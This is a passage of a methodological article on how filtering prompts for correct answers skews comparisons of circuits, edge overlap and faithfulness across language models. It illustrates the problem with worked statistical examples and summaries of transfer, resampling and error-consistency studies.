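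In the second case, the size of the composition effect also depends on which mix of prompts is used as the reference. The gap between the retained averages is 0.22. If researchers compare the models on B's mix, which is also the mix in the shared set, 0.04 of the gap comes from the models and 0.18 from the prompts. If they use A's mix, 0.16 comes from the models and 0.06 from the prompts. Kitagawa's method averages the two results, which gives 0.10 for the models and 0.12 for the prompts.

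Changing the mix of prompts can even move the two models' averages in opposite directions. Suppose B's effects are 0.4 on short prompts and 0.6 on long ones. Moving from A's mix of prompts to B's then raises A's average by 0.18 but lowers B's by 0.06. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found reversals like this in data on hospital deaths among men and women in intensive care. In one group of patients, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of the gap. With men as the reference, the same differences slightly favoured men, though that estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

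Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the data. With linear regression, at least one part of the split changed sign in 27 subsets, but the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two. TabPFN, a pretrained transformer, produced 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. The researchers recommend always reporting results for both references.

Interpretability researchers can follow this advice more easily than hospital statisticians. Nobody can observe how one hospital's patients would have fared at another, so statisticians have to estimate it with a regression. Researchers can run a language model on any prompt, so they can measure B's average on A's retained set directly. They have to relax the correctness filter for B, because A's set includes prompts that B gets wrong.

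### Selecting prompts after the models have answered

A correctness filter is applied after a model has answered, so the prompts that remain depend partly on the model. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) describes the general problem. Suppose a treatment affects a later event, and the event and the outcome share causes. If researchers look only at cases in which the event happened, the treatment and the outcome will usually be associated, even if the treatment changes nobody's outcome. In the example with the identical heads, the treatment is the choice of model, the later event is a right answer, and the shared cause is prompt length, which affects both B's accuracy and the head's effect.

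*Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* gives a medical example. An aggressive treatment prevents some cases of kidney failure but has no effect on any patient's risk of a heart attack. But among patients who develop kidney failure, the heart attack rate differs by 6 percentage points between the treated group and the others. This is because the treatment changes which patients develop kidney failure, so the two groups with kidney failure are no longer alike.

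One solution in medicine is to compare outcomes only for patients who would survive with either treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the result the survivor average causal effect. The equivalent group for language models is the shared set of prompts that all the models answer correctly. Researchers can identify this set by giving every prompt to every model, whereas doctors cannot identify the patients with certainty because each patient receives only one treatment.

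The analogy with wage studies is imperfect because a head still has a measurable effect on a prompt that the model gets wrong, whereas a person without a job has no wage. Wage comparisons are therefore well defined only among people who would be employed in either case, but models can also legitimately be compared on the full set of prompts. The full set is better if the claim is about how the models handle the task in general.

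### Filtering on the quantity being measured

So far, correctness has been linked to the head's effect through length. Correctness is linked more directly to the measurement when researchers keep only prompts with a positive logit difference and then report the average logit difference, because the filter removes the lowest values from that average.

Suppose that logit differences follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each model, with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 1 for model A and 3 for model B. The mean of the positive values is

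μ + σ × φ(μ/σ) / Φ(μ/σ)

where μ is the original mean, σ is the standard deviation, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. For A this gives 1 + 2 × 0.352 / 0.691, or about 2.0.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all prompts | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of prompts kept | 69% | 93% | |
| Mean of kept prompts | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

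The filter removes more low values from the weaker model, which shrinks the measured gap between the models by more than a third. The models' logits do differ on every kind of prompt, and no way of sorting the prompts into types would recover the part of the gap that the filter removed.

A shared set helps more when the same prompts are hard for both models. If B's logit difference is exactly 2 higher than A's on every prompt, the shared set restores the full gap of 2. If the two models' logit differences are unrelated, the gap on the shared set is still only 1.3, because filtering on one model's answers then doesn't change the other's average. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap is about 1.6.

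The filter also affects measurements of individual heads. Apart from a final normalisation step, a logit difference is the sum of contributions from the model's components. Suppose that one head's contribution is normally distributed in both models, with a mean of 0.5 logits and a standard deviation of 1, and is independent of the other contributions. If the head accounts for a quarter of the variance in the logit difference, it also accounts for a quarter of the increase that the filter causes in the average logit difference. On the retained prompts, the head's average contribution is 0.75 logits in A and 0.57 in B. The head again appears to matter more in the weaker model, but this time the effect doesn't depend on differences between types of prompt.

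### Edge overlap

The split works for averages, so it applies to the edge scores used to find a circuit but not to the circuit itself. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the search for a circuit as two steps. Researchers first average each edge's score over the prompts, then apply a selection rule, such as keeping the highest-scoring edges. This rule can turn a tiny change in the scores into a large change in the circuit.

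In the following example, models A and B have identical layouts and edge scores. Their retained sets come from the earlier example, so 60% of A's retained prompts and 90% of B's are short.

| | Score on short prompts | Score on long prompts | Average on A's set | Average on B's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Edge 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Edge 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

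If researchers keep the two best edges, A's circuit is edges 1 and 3 and B's is edges 1 and 2. The overlap is 1/3, although the models are the same. If long prompts made up 36% of A's set instead of 40%, edge 2 would rank just above edge 3 and the overlap would jump to 1. Because the overlap can jump like this, researchers cannot assign each group of prompts its own share of it.

They can instead search for both circuits again on the shared set, with the same number of edges, and see how much the overlap changes. Some change could occur by chance because the shared set is smaller than either retained set. To estimate how much, they can draw random subsets of A's retained set, each as large as the shared set, and find a circuit on each. If A's circuit from the shared set resembles these circuits about as much as they resemble each other, there is no sign of a composition effect.

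Circuits can vary widely with the random sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times for each of three standard tasks, repeated the whole circuit search each time, and found that the circuits were unstable. They recommend that researchers routinely repeat the search on resampled prompts and report how much the circuits vary.

The same baseline would help readers interpret overlaps within one model. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* reports that the circuit for sums in numerals has an average overlap of 0.145 with the English circuit and 0.078 with the Spanish one. Two numeral circuits from different samples of sums would also overlap imperfectly, so the change of format can explain only part of the shortfall from 1.

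Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use resampling to build the circuit, by identifying edges whose scores are consistent across samples. This made their circuits more faithful. Resampling reduces noise but would not remove a composition effect, because an edge that matters on long prompts will score well in every sample from a set with many long prompts.

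### Faithfulness

Whether the split applies to faithfulness depends on whether researchers divide before or after averaging. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defines faithfulness as an average of per-prompt ratios, so the split holds exactly. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) averages the logit differences over the dataset before dividing. This is more stable when some denominators are small, but the result is no longer a simple average over prompts, so the split does not directly apply. Cai and colleagues note that their own method likewise does not directly apply to the F1-score, which is also not an average over examples.

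Dividing afterwards gives more weight to prompts on which the full model and the empty circuit are far apart. Two models can therefore weight the same prompts differently. Suppose that a shared set has equal numbers of short and long prompts, and that each model's circuit recovers 90% of the behaviour on short prompts and 50% on long ones:

| | Full model minus empty circuit, short | Full model minus empty circuit, long | Faithfulness on the whole set |
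|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 4.0 | (3.6 + 2.0) / 8.0 = 0.70 |
| Model B | 6.0 | 2.0 | (5.4 + 1.0) / 8.0 = 0.80 |

B's circuit looks better even though the two circuits do equally well on each type of prompt and the prompts are the same, so a shared set is not enough to prevent this distortion. Researchers can apply the split separately to the average numerator and the average denominator, and report both. They can also report faithfulness for each type of prompt, or weight the types the same way for both models.

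Researchers should also calculate faithfulness in the same way for every model, including the values they use to replace activations outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes in method often led to significantly different scores. The choice of prompts can affect both the search for a circuit and the test of it, so testing every model on the same prompts does not undo the effect of searching on different ones.

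### When filtering does no harm

Survey statisticians have a formula for the error that selection causes. Xiao-Li Meng derived it in 2018, and *Big data, big problems* (2021) writes it out for people who do or do not answer a survey. For a model's prompts, it becomes

retained average − full average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here, f is the fraction of prompts the filter keeps for a model, σ is the standard deviation of the measurement over the full set, and ρ is the correlation between the measurement and whether a prompt is kept. In the example with identical heads, model B has ρ = 0.75, f = 0.6 and σ = 0.29, which gives an error of 0.18. For model A, the filter keeps 90% of each type of prompt, so ρ is zero and the retained average is correct.

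The number of prompts enters the formula only through f. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an online survey in India that had about 25,000 respondents a week but overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by an average of 37 percentage points. The typical correlation was only 0.004, but the survey reached such a small fraction of the population that it was about as accurate as a random sample of two people.

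Filtering a language model's prompts for correctness usually keeps a much larger fraction, but low accuracy still magnifies the error. If researchers kept only the correctly answered sums in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, √((1 − f) / f) at the median accuracies would be 0.38 for numerals, 2.1 for Spanish words and 3.7 for Italian words. With the same ρ and σ, the error would be almost ten times as large for Italian words as for numerals.

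Filtering leaves a model's average unchanged if the measurement is the same on every prompt, if the model gets every prompt right, or if correctness is uncorrelated with the measurement. The difference between two models' averages is also unchanged if filtering shifts both by the same amount. Errors in the same direction partly cancel in a comparison. Yang and colleagues found that the vaccination surveys they studied were more informative about changes over time, and about differences between men and women, than about the overall vaccination rate.

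Researchers can check whether a measurement varies across types of prompt by comparing types that differ in only one respect, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* does. If a circuit fails to transfer from one type to the other, that difference is the only possible cause. Circuits do vary within some tasks, so researchers should not assume without testing that a measurement is the same for every type of prompt.

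It is often easier to show that two models keep nearly the same prompts. In one experiment in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Gemma answered 2,284 of 2,304 prompts correctly and Qwen answered 2,257, so filtering would have made little difference. At most 47 of Gemma's correct prompts could be missing from Qwen's, and at most 20 of Qwen's from Gemma's. For an effect that lies between 0 and 1 on every prompt, the difference in retained prompts could change the gap between the models' averages by at most 47/2,284 + 20/2,257, or about 0.03.

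Two models with similar accuracy can still have different retained sets. In the comparison by Punzo and colleagues, filtering kept slightly less than half of the pairs for every model, so any two retained sets could in principle have no pairs in common. Researchers need to report the size of the shared set as well as the accuracies.

Even when two models retain the same prompts, comparing them on those prompts can misrepresent the whole task. If both models in the earlier example kept the same 540 short and 60 long prompts, there would be no composition effects. But if B's head had an effect of 0.6 on long prompts, the gap between the models would be 0.04 on the retained set and 0.16 on the full set.

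## Does a model use different circuits for different prompts of one task?

If a model used the same circuit for every prompt of a task, and each component's importance stayed the same across prompts, it would hardly matter which prompts a filter removed. The danger of filtering therefore depends on how much circuits vary within a task, and on whether they vary more than between two random samples of the same prompts.

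### Testing a circuit on another version of the task

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, adding numbers, completing a repeated sequence, and recalling which object is in which box, called entity binding ("The pen is in box A, the cup is in box B. Box A contains the"). The variants they compared differ in complexity, sentence structure or the kind of words. For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, and kept another 200 prompts for testing. The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

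They then tested each circuit on the prompts of other variants. If a circuit from variant i has a faithfulness of 0.70 on variant j's test prompts and j's own circuit has 0.90, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. Some of that shortfall could be chance, because faithfulness is estimated from only 200 prompts. To measure this noise, the researchers drew two random resamples of j's test prompts and calculated the difference in the faithfulness of j's own circuit between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as j's noise floor. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 points.

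The largest failures to transfer came from lists of eight boxes. On questions about the eighth box, Qwen's circuit for that position had a faithfulness of 0.93, while its circuit for the first position had 0.27. Transfer failed in only one direction, since the eighth-position circuit scored no lower than the first-position circuit on questions about the first box. The paper's text also gives 0.93 as the first-position circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full table lists 0.80.

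| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The researchers dropped a 137th pair because the full model and the empty circuit had almost the same score on one variant, which raised its noise floor to about 122 points.

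Three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. On the other three tasks, 15 of 35 pairs transfer in both directions. Even a small shortfall can count as a failure. No addition circuit falls more than about 3 points short on another variant, but the noise floors for addition are so low that two pairs still count as transferring in only one direction.

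Rai, Geva and Yao treat the seven pairs whose circuits transfer in neither direction as their best evidence for separate mechanisms. In all three models, circuits fail to transfer between sentences with ordinary names and sentences with labels such as "Person X". In Llama, they also fail to transfer between sentences with three names and sentences with an extra clause. The other three pairs all involve the last of the eight boxes. One of these, in Qwen, is borderline because the eighth-position circuit falls 5.9 points short on fourth-position prompts, just above the floor of 5.3.

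One-way transfer is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. Or the search may just have found a better circuit for one variant. The noise floor doesn't account for this, because it covers random variation in the test prompts but not in the search. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the circuit found on passive sentences has a faithfulness of 0.52 on those sentences, while a circuit found on active sentences that mention the giver first reaches 0.85 on them. The passive circuit falls 13 points short on the active sentences, which counts as a failure to transfer.

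When the researchers patched edges directly instead of estimating their effects from gradients, that shortfall disappeared. The passive circuit then scored 0.98 on the active sentences, compared with 0.94 for the active circuit. The name and label circuits, however, still fell almost 30 points short on each other's prompts. Some of the 86 one-way results may therefore come from the search method, but the difference between names and labels in GPT-2 probably does not.

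### One circuit that covers two mechanisms

Researchers who find one faithful circuit for a whole set of prompts might conclude that the model has one mechanism for them. Rai, Geva and Yao tested this by mixing prompts from two different tasks in equal numbers and searching for a single circuit. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
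|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task is nearly useless on the other task's prompts, yet the mixed circuit does well on both because the search has joined two circuits. In the mixed circuit, 28% of the edges appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The faithfulness score alone does not reveal this. The search does not always join circuits this way. With the older method that takes the gradient only at the clean prompt, the mixed circuit for these tasks reached 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

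A correctness filter can change the proportions of such a mixture, and the change can differ between models. Qwen answers 67.8% of entity-binding prompts correctly when the list has two boxes and 98.2% when it has five. For Llama, the figures are 96.2% and 95.0%. If a set had equal numbers of both lengths, two-box prompts would make up 41% of the filtered set for Qwen and 50% for Llama. In both models, the two-box circuit falls well short on five-box prompts, with a faithfulness of 0.63 against 0.98 in Qwen and 0.76 against 1.03 in Llama.

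A shift from 50% to 41% would probably have little effect on what the circuit can do. When Rai, Geva and Yao varied the proportions of indirect-object and sequence prompts in GPT-2, the mixed circuit did as well on indirect objects as a dedicated circuit once indirect-object prompts made up 40% of the total, and 88% as well at 30%. With no indirect-object prompts, it did worse than the empty circuit. If mixtures within a task behave in the same way, a filter is most likely to make the circuit less faithful when it removes nearly all the prompts of one type. Smaller shifts could still change edge overlap, as in the earlier example with three edges.

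Researchers can look for hidden types of prompt by grouping prompts before they search for circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao clustered prompts by which edges scored highly on each one, without using the variant labels. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits transfer in neither direction, the clusters largely separated the two variants, and in four of the seven, the clusters' circuits also worked on clearly different prompts. Circuits from random groups did so in two of the seven. For the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Clustering can therefore reveal the clearest differences, but it cannot show that a set of prompts is uniform.

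### Common words and rare words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues kept the structure of the prompts fixed and changed only how common the words were. In their copying task, a model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should repeat the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, and the researchers matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition draws on all four bands, with common words appearing more often. The researchers searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

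The researchers found no sign that the circuits for different bands computed different things, although their edges differed and rarer words gave larger circuits. Edges found for only one band also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core that most bands shared accounted for nearly all the performance. When the researchers swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, the activations were interchangeable. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits, again with no sign that they computed different things. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results for structure and transfer.

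A test too weak to detect real differences could also produce a result like this. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, disabling components showed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the circuit tests detected the difference in both structure and function. On the main task, the smallest accuracy advantage the tests had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The researchers did not look for specialisation at particular word positions or in features inside a component.

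The researchers ran each circuit without the edges that the search had rejected. Some studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in a circuit, including the rejected ones. Doing so raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which would make almost any circuit appear to transfer.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that earlier work found models copy rare words less accurately. Filtering for correct answers would therefore tend to leave a weak model with a larger share of common words. These results suggest that this shift could change which edges the search finds without changing the mechanism. A comparison based on edge overlap might then show a difference between two sets of prompts even though the model processes both in the same way.

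The two studies do not contradict each other on copying tasks, which both include. In the transfer study, all nine pairs for sequence completion, a copying task, worked in both directions. Apart from two small failures on the addition task, the failures came from indirect objects and entity binding, where most of the variants changed the structure of the sentence, the number of names or boxes, or the position of the answer. Replacing names with labels changes positions as well as vocabulary, because it puts the word "Person" before each label. Both sets of results fit the view that rarer words do not change the mechanism, while changes in structure or position sometimes do.

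The studies also differ in their models and search methods, which leaves some doubt. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, a method that removes an edge when replacing its signal barely changes the model's output. On their task, for models above 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. EAP-IG did much better in the transfer study, where its circuits had a median faithfulness of 0.90 on their own prompts, but the two studies measure success differently. Repeating the transfer study with ACDC would show how many of the failures depend on the method.

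*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) suggests that circuits that look different may not do the same thing. In one model on one task, circuits from different reasonable analyses were functionally almost unrelated (Cohen's kappa of 0.0146, where 0 is chance agreement). The analyses varied the metric, corruption method and circuit size as well as the prompts, so this result does not conflict with the frequency study, which held the method fixed.

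### The facts that GPT-2 XL gets right

In the transfer study, the researchers wrote the variants themselves, but a model can also use several mechanisms that nobody has labelled across the prompts it answers correctly. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied 1,209 statements from CounterFact that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and concluded that multi-layer perceptrons in the middle layers recall facts. Other researchers have since widely used these "known" facts.

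In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) checked how many of the 1,209 answers might come from shortcuts. For example, GPT-2 XL can name Italy as Giuseppe Angeli's country because the name sounds Italian, even without any stored information about him. To detect such shortcuts, the researchers asked the model where a name was common. They also replaced the subject with a word such as "he" or "it" and checked whether the original answer was among the model's ten most likely next words. These tests flagged 510 answers, 335 because of the prompt's wording, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both.

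They also counted Wikipedia page views for each subject in 2019, on the assumption that a model is unlikely to have memorised facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 views. Combining the two checks gives these approximate numbers:

| | More than 1,000 views | 1,000 views or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible shortcut | 338 | 172 |
| No shortcut detected | 478 | 193 |

Another 28 facts are missing from the page-view counts. Only the 478 facts at the lower left, 40% of the set, look like good candidates for exact recall. The tests show that a shortcut is available, but not that the model uses it, so the model may also have memorised some of the 338 popular facts. Some of the 478 may be lucky guesses. Saynova and colleagues could not test for guessing because their test requires several wordings of each fact and CounterFact has only one.

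Researchers find different things inside the model depending on whether it uses exact recall, takes a shortcut or guesses. Saynova and colleagues built new sets of prompts for each case, then corrupted the subject and restored activations one position and layer at a time. For exact recall in GPT-2 XL, the MLPs in the middle layers had the clearest effect, at the end of the subject's name. For guesses, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, and for shortcuts no position stood out. When they mixed roughly equal numbers of all three, the average again showed the middle-layer effect, although about two-thirds of the prompts were shortcuts or guesses, which did not show it on their own.

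This experiment shows that an average over several kinds of prompt can look like the result for one kind. It does not prove that the original 1,209 facts produced a misleading average. The shortcut prompts were about invented people and places, so they had no right answers, and a correctness filter would also remove many guesses.

The mix of recall and shortcuts probably also differs between models. Saynova and colleagues applied the same criteria to the same pool of facts and found 191 that GPT-2 XL appeared to recall exactly, 580 for Llama 2 7B and 601 for Llama 2 13B. If a weaker model gets more of its correct answers from shortcuts, its middle layers could seem less important on average, even if both models recall memorised facts in the same way. Keeping only the prompts each model answers correctly would not remove that difference.

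### How much circuits differ by chance

Méloux and colleagues measured how unstable EAP-IG circuits are, using three tasks and three models. The average edge overlap between circuits was 0.79 when they generated new prompts in the same way and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. It was only 0.56 for bootstrap samples, which draw from the original prompts with replacement.

The bootstrap figure is probably too low to be the baseline for a filter. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, whereas a filter never repeats a prompt. Random subsets without repeats, as suggested earlier, resemble a filtered set more closely.

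Overlap also depends on circuit size. In one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found indirect-object circuits with only 3 to 12 edges, depending on the settings. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of only 6/8, or 0.75. The Llama circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their overlap is a poor guide to how stable a larger, more faithful circuit would be.

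The transfer study has a baseline for larger circuits. When Rai, Geva and Yao split the prompts of one variant into two halves and searched on each, the overlap was 0.58. Two random sets of edges of the same size would overlap by 0.026. Against that baseline, the median overlaps between variants are:

| Result of the transfer test | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| Transfer both ways | 0.54 |
| Transfer one way | 0.55 |
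| Transfer neither way | 0.45 |

Overlap therefore does little to distinguish one-way transfer from full transfer, and both values are close to the 0.58 overlap between two halves of the same variant. Only the pairs that transfer in neither direction have lower overlap, and for some of them the difference is small. The difference is clearest for names and labels, whose overlap is 0.30 in GPT-2, 0.38 in Llama and 0.39 in Qwen. The halves contained fewer prompts than the full variants, so the baseline might be somewhat higher than 0.58 with equal numbers of prompts.

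Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the highest-scoring components overlap between individual prompts, rather than how much a circuit changes when researchers resample a whole set of prompts. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. They then defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

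With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for each prompt, but only 3.9% at the level of individual neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons. Whether two prompts use "the same circuit" therefore depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the model.

The 88.6% also overstates how much the prompts have in common as examples of one task. Component circuits for different tasks, such as addition and science questions, overlapped by 0.56 on average. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Many of the shared components were whole perceptron blocks, which made up more than 90% of the circuits in the two Gemma models and may perform functions that every task needs. Finding the same blocks for two retained sets is therefore weak evidence that the model handles both sets in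 the same way.

The amount of chance variation differs between models, so a baseline measured on one model cannot be used for another. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 100-edge circuits from random halves of the same prompts. On two tasks, Gemma-3-27B's circuits were less consistent than Gemma-3-12B's, even with the same number of prompts. Consistency also did not guarantee a good circuit, since the 12B model's circuits for open-ended judgments were consistent but had a faithfulness near zero.

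A different search method can reduce the noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, which found circuits that were more stable across samples than EAP-IG's and about as faithful. The experiments treat each sentence template separately because different templates activated distinct circuits, so CEAP would not remove composition effects.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in the image models it studied became steadily more stable as the number of examples grew. If language models behave the same way, this supports the earlier concern that a small retained set can lower edge overlap by itself.

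## How is a shared set built, and what does it leave out?

Because a model can use different circuits for different kinds of prompts, the safest way to compare several models is to test them all on the same ones. A shared set does this and still leaves out wrong answers. Researchers can build one in four steps:

1. Write one pool of prompts and keep those that suit every model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.
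2. Run every model on the whole pool and mark the answers with a single rule.
3. Keep the prompts that every model gets right.
4. Divide these into a discovery set, for finding circuits, and a test set, for measuring faithfulness, with the same division for every model.

As a check on their main results, Punzo and colleagues built a shared set from the 3,076 of 9,532 pairs on which all four models passed the two-sign filter. They used 500 of these pairs to find circuits and the other 2,576 to test those circuits.

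Skipping the first step can give models different prompts before they have answered anything. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses a separate list of single-token words for each model, with about 7,500 words for the GPT-2 family and 28,000 for Gemma-2 2B. The longer list probably contains more rare words. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compares names that a tokenizer keeps whole with names that it splits into short fragments. The usable pairs of names differed slightly across its eight models, but the overall pattern remained when one analysis was repeated on 47 pairs that suited all eight.

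Marking answers by the same rule in every model also requires using the same list of possible answers. Punzo and colleagues averaged across 450 nouns for people in GPT-2 small but 401 in Llama and Qwen, because the tokenizers differ. A pair with a score near zero could pass with one list and fail with the other.

The final division into discovery and test prompts also needs care. Punzo and colleagues drew their discovery pairs from those with a large margin between the clean and corrupted prompts. Margins differ between models, so drawing a separate sample for each model could select different prompts. Researchers can avoid this by drawing only from pairs with a large margin in every model. They should also keep near-copies of a prompt on the same side of the division. Punzo and colleagues combined many nouns with the same pairs of verbs, and suggest that a stronger test would use different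 words for discovery and testing.

### How many prompts remain

If k models have accuracies a₁ to aₖ on the pool, the shared fraction s must satisfy

max(0, a₁ + … + aₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ s ≤ the smallest accuracy

Suppose three models answer 95%, 74% and 60% of 1,000 prompts correctly, and the filter keeps only the prompts that all three get right. The models make 50, 260 and 400 errors. If no two models fail on the same prompt, the filter removes 710 prompts and leaves 290. If the other two models get right every prompt that the weakest model gets right, 600 remain. If the models' successes are independent, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.74 × 0.60, or about 422.

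Models tend to succeed on the same prompts. If the four models in the animacy study had succeeded independently of one another, they would have shared only about 485 pairs. They shared 3,076, much closer to the maximum possible, the 4,300 that Qwen retained. Some of this agreement may come from the repeated verbs, since a verb pair that works with one noun will often work with another.

### Measuring overlap beyond chance

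Two accurate models will agree on many prompts even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure called error consistency, which applies Cohen's kappa to right and wrong answers:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the fraction of prompts that both models get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what this fraction would be if the models' errors were independent, a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. A kappa of 0 means that observed agreement equals expected agreement, and a kappa of 1 means that the models get exactly the same prompts right.

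*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that kappa is a rescaled covariance between two sets of scores. For two models, this gives the size of the shared set directly:

s = a₁a₂ + κ × (1 − expected agreement) / 2

Suppose two models answer 74% and 60% of the prompts correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on about 44% of prompts, and their expected agreement, counting prompts both get right or both get wrong, is 0.444 + 0.104 = 0.548. If their kappa is 0.4, the fraction both get right rises to 0.444 + 0.4 × 0.226, or about 53%, where 0.226 is half of 1 − 0.548.

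Differences in accuracy limit how high kappa can be. If a model with 95% accuracy correctly answers every prompt that a model with 60% accuracy does, their overlap is as large as possible, but kappa is only 0.15. For models with 74% and 60% accuracy, the maximum is 0.69. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, therefore warn against interpreting kappa without the accuracies. They also show that when two models are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.4, for example, is what would result if the second model copied the first model's success or failure on 40% of prompts and answered independently on the rest.

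Researchers who have already run every model can count the shared prompts directly. Kappa is more useful for planning, when they want to estimate the overlap from a small pilot. Klein and colleagues found that 400 trials give a 95% interval about 0.2 wide when the true kappa is 0.5. For two models at 70%, this makes the interval for the size of the shared set about 4 percentage points wide, which is precise enough for most plans.

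With three or more models, even exact values for every pair aren't enough. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that accuracies and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together. The same is true of how often they all succeed, as four prompts are enough to show:

| | Models that are right in case 1 | Models that are right in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
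| Prompt 1 | A, B, C | A, B |
| Prompt 2 | A | A, C |
| Prompt 3 | B | B, C |
| Prompt 4 | C | none |

In both cases, each model has 50% accuracy, each pair of models shares one prompt, and every kappa is 0. But the set shared by all three models contains one prompt in case 1 and none in case 2.

### How often language models fail together

Chen measured correlations between models' right and wrong answers on several tests. When two models have the same accuracy, this correlation equals kappa.

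| Test | Models | Average correlation between two models | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of four easier tests | 15 | 0.46 | 16 of 480 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam | 15 | 0.38 | 6 of 200 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 0.53 | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 0.27 | 5 of 63 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 52 | 0.25 | 0 of 130 |

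If two models each answer 70% of prompts correctly, correlations between 0.25 and 0.53 mean that both would answer 54–60% of the prompts correctly, compared with 49% by chance. The tests that produced these correlations are very different from the short, uniform prompts in circuit studies. But agreement on the animacy pairs is probably not much weaker, because the four-model overlap implies a kappa of at least 0.3 between any two models.

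The models in circuit studies are also usually smaller than Chen's. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested up to 15 small models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.60, depending on the question set. These errors measure how far an estimate was off and in which direction, rather than whether an answer was right or wrong, but the correlations too suggest that some questions are hard for most models.

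Other studies look at which wrong answer the models choose. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Agreement was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same company.

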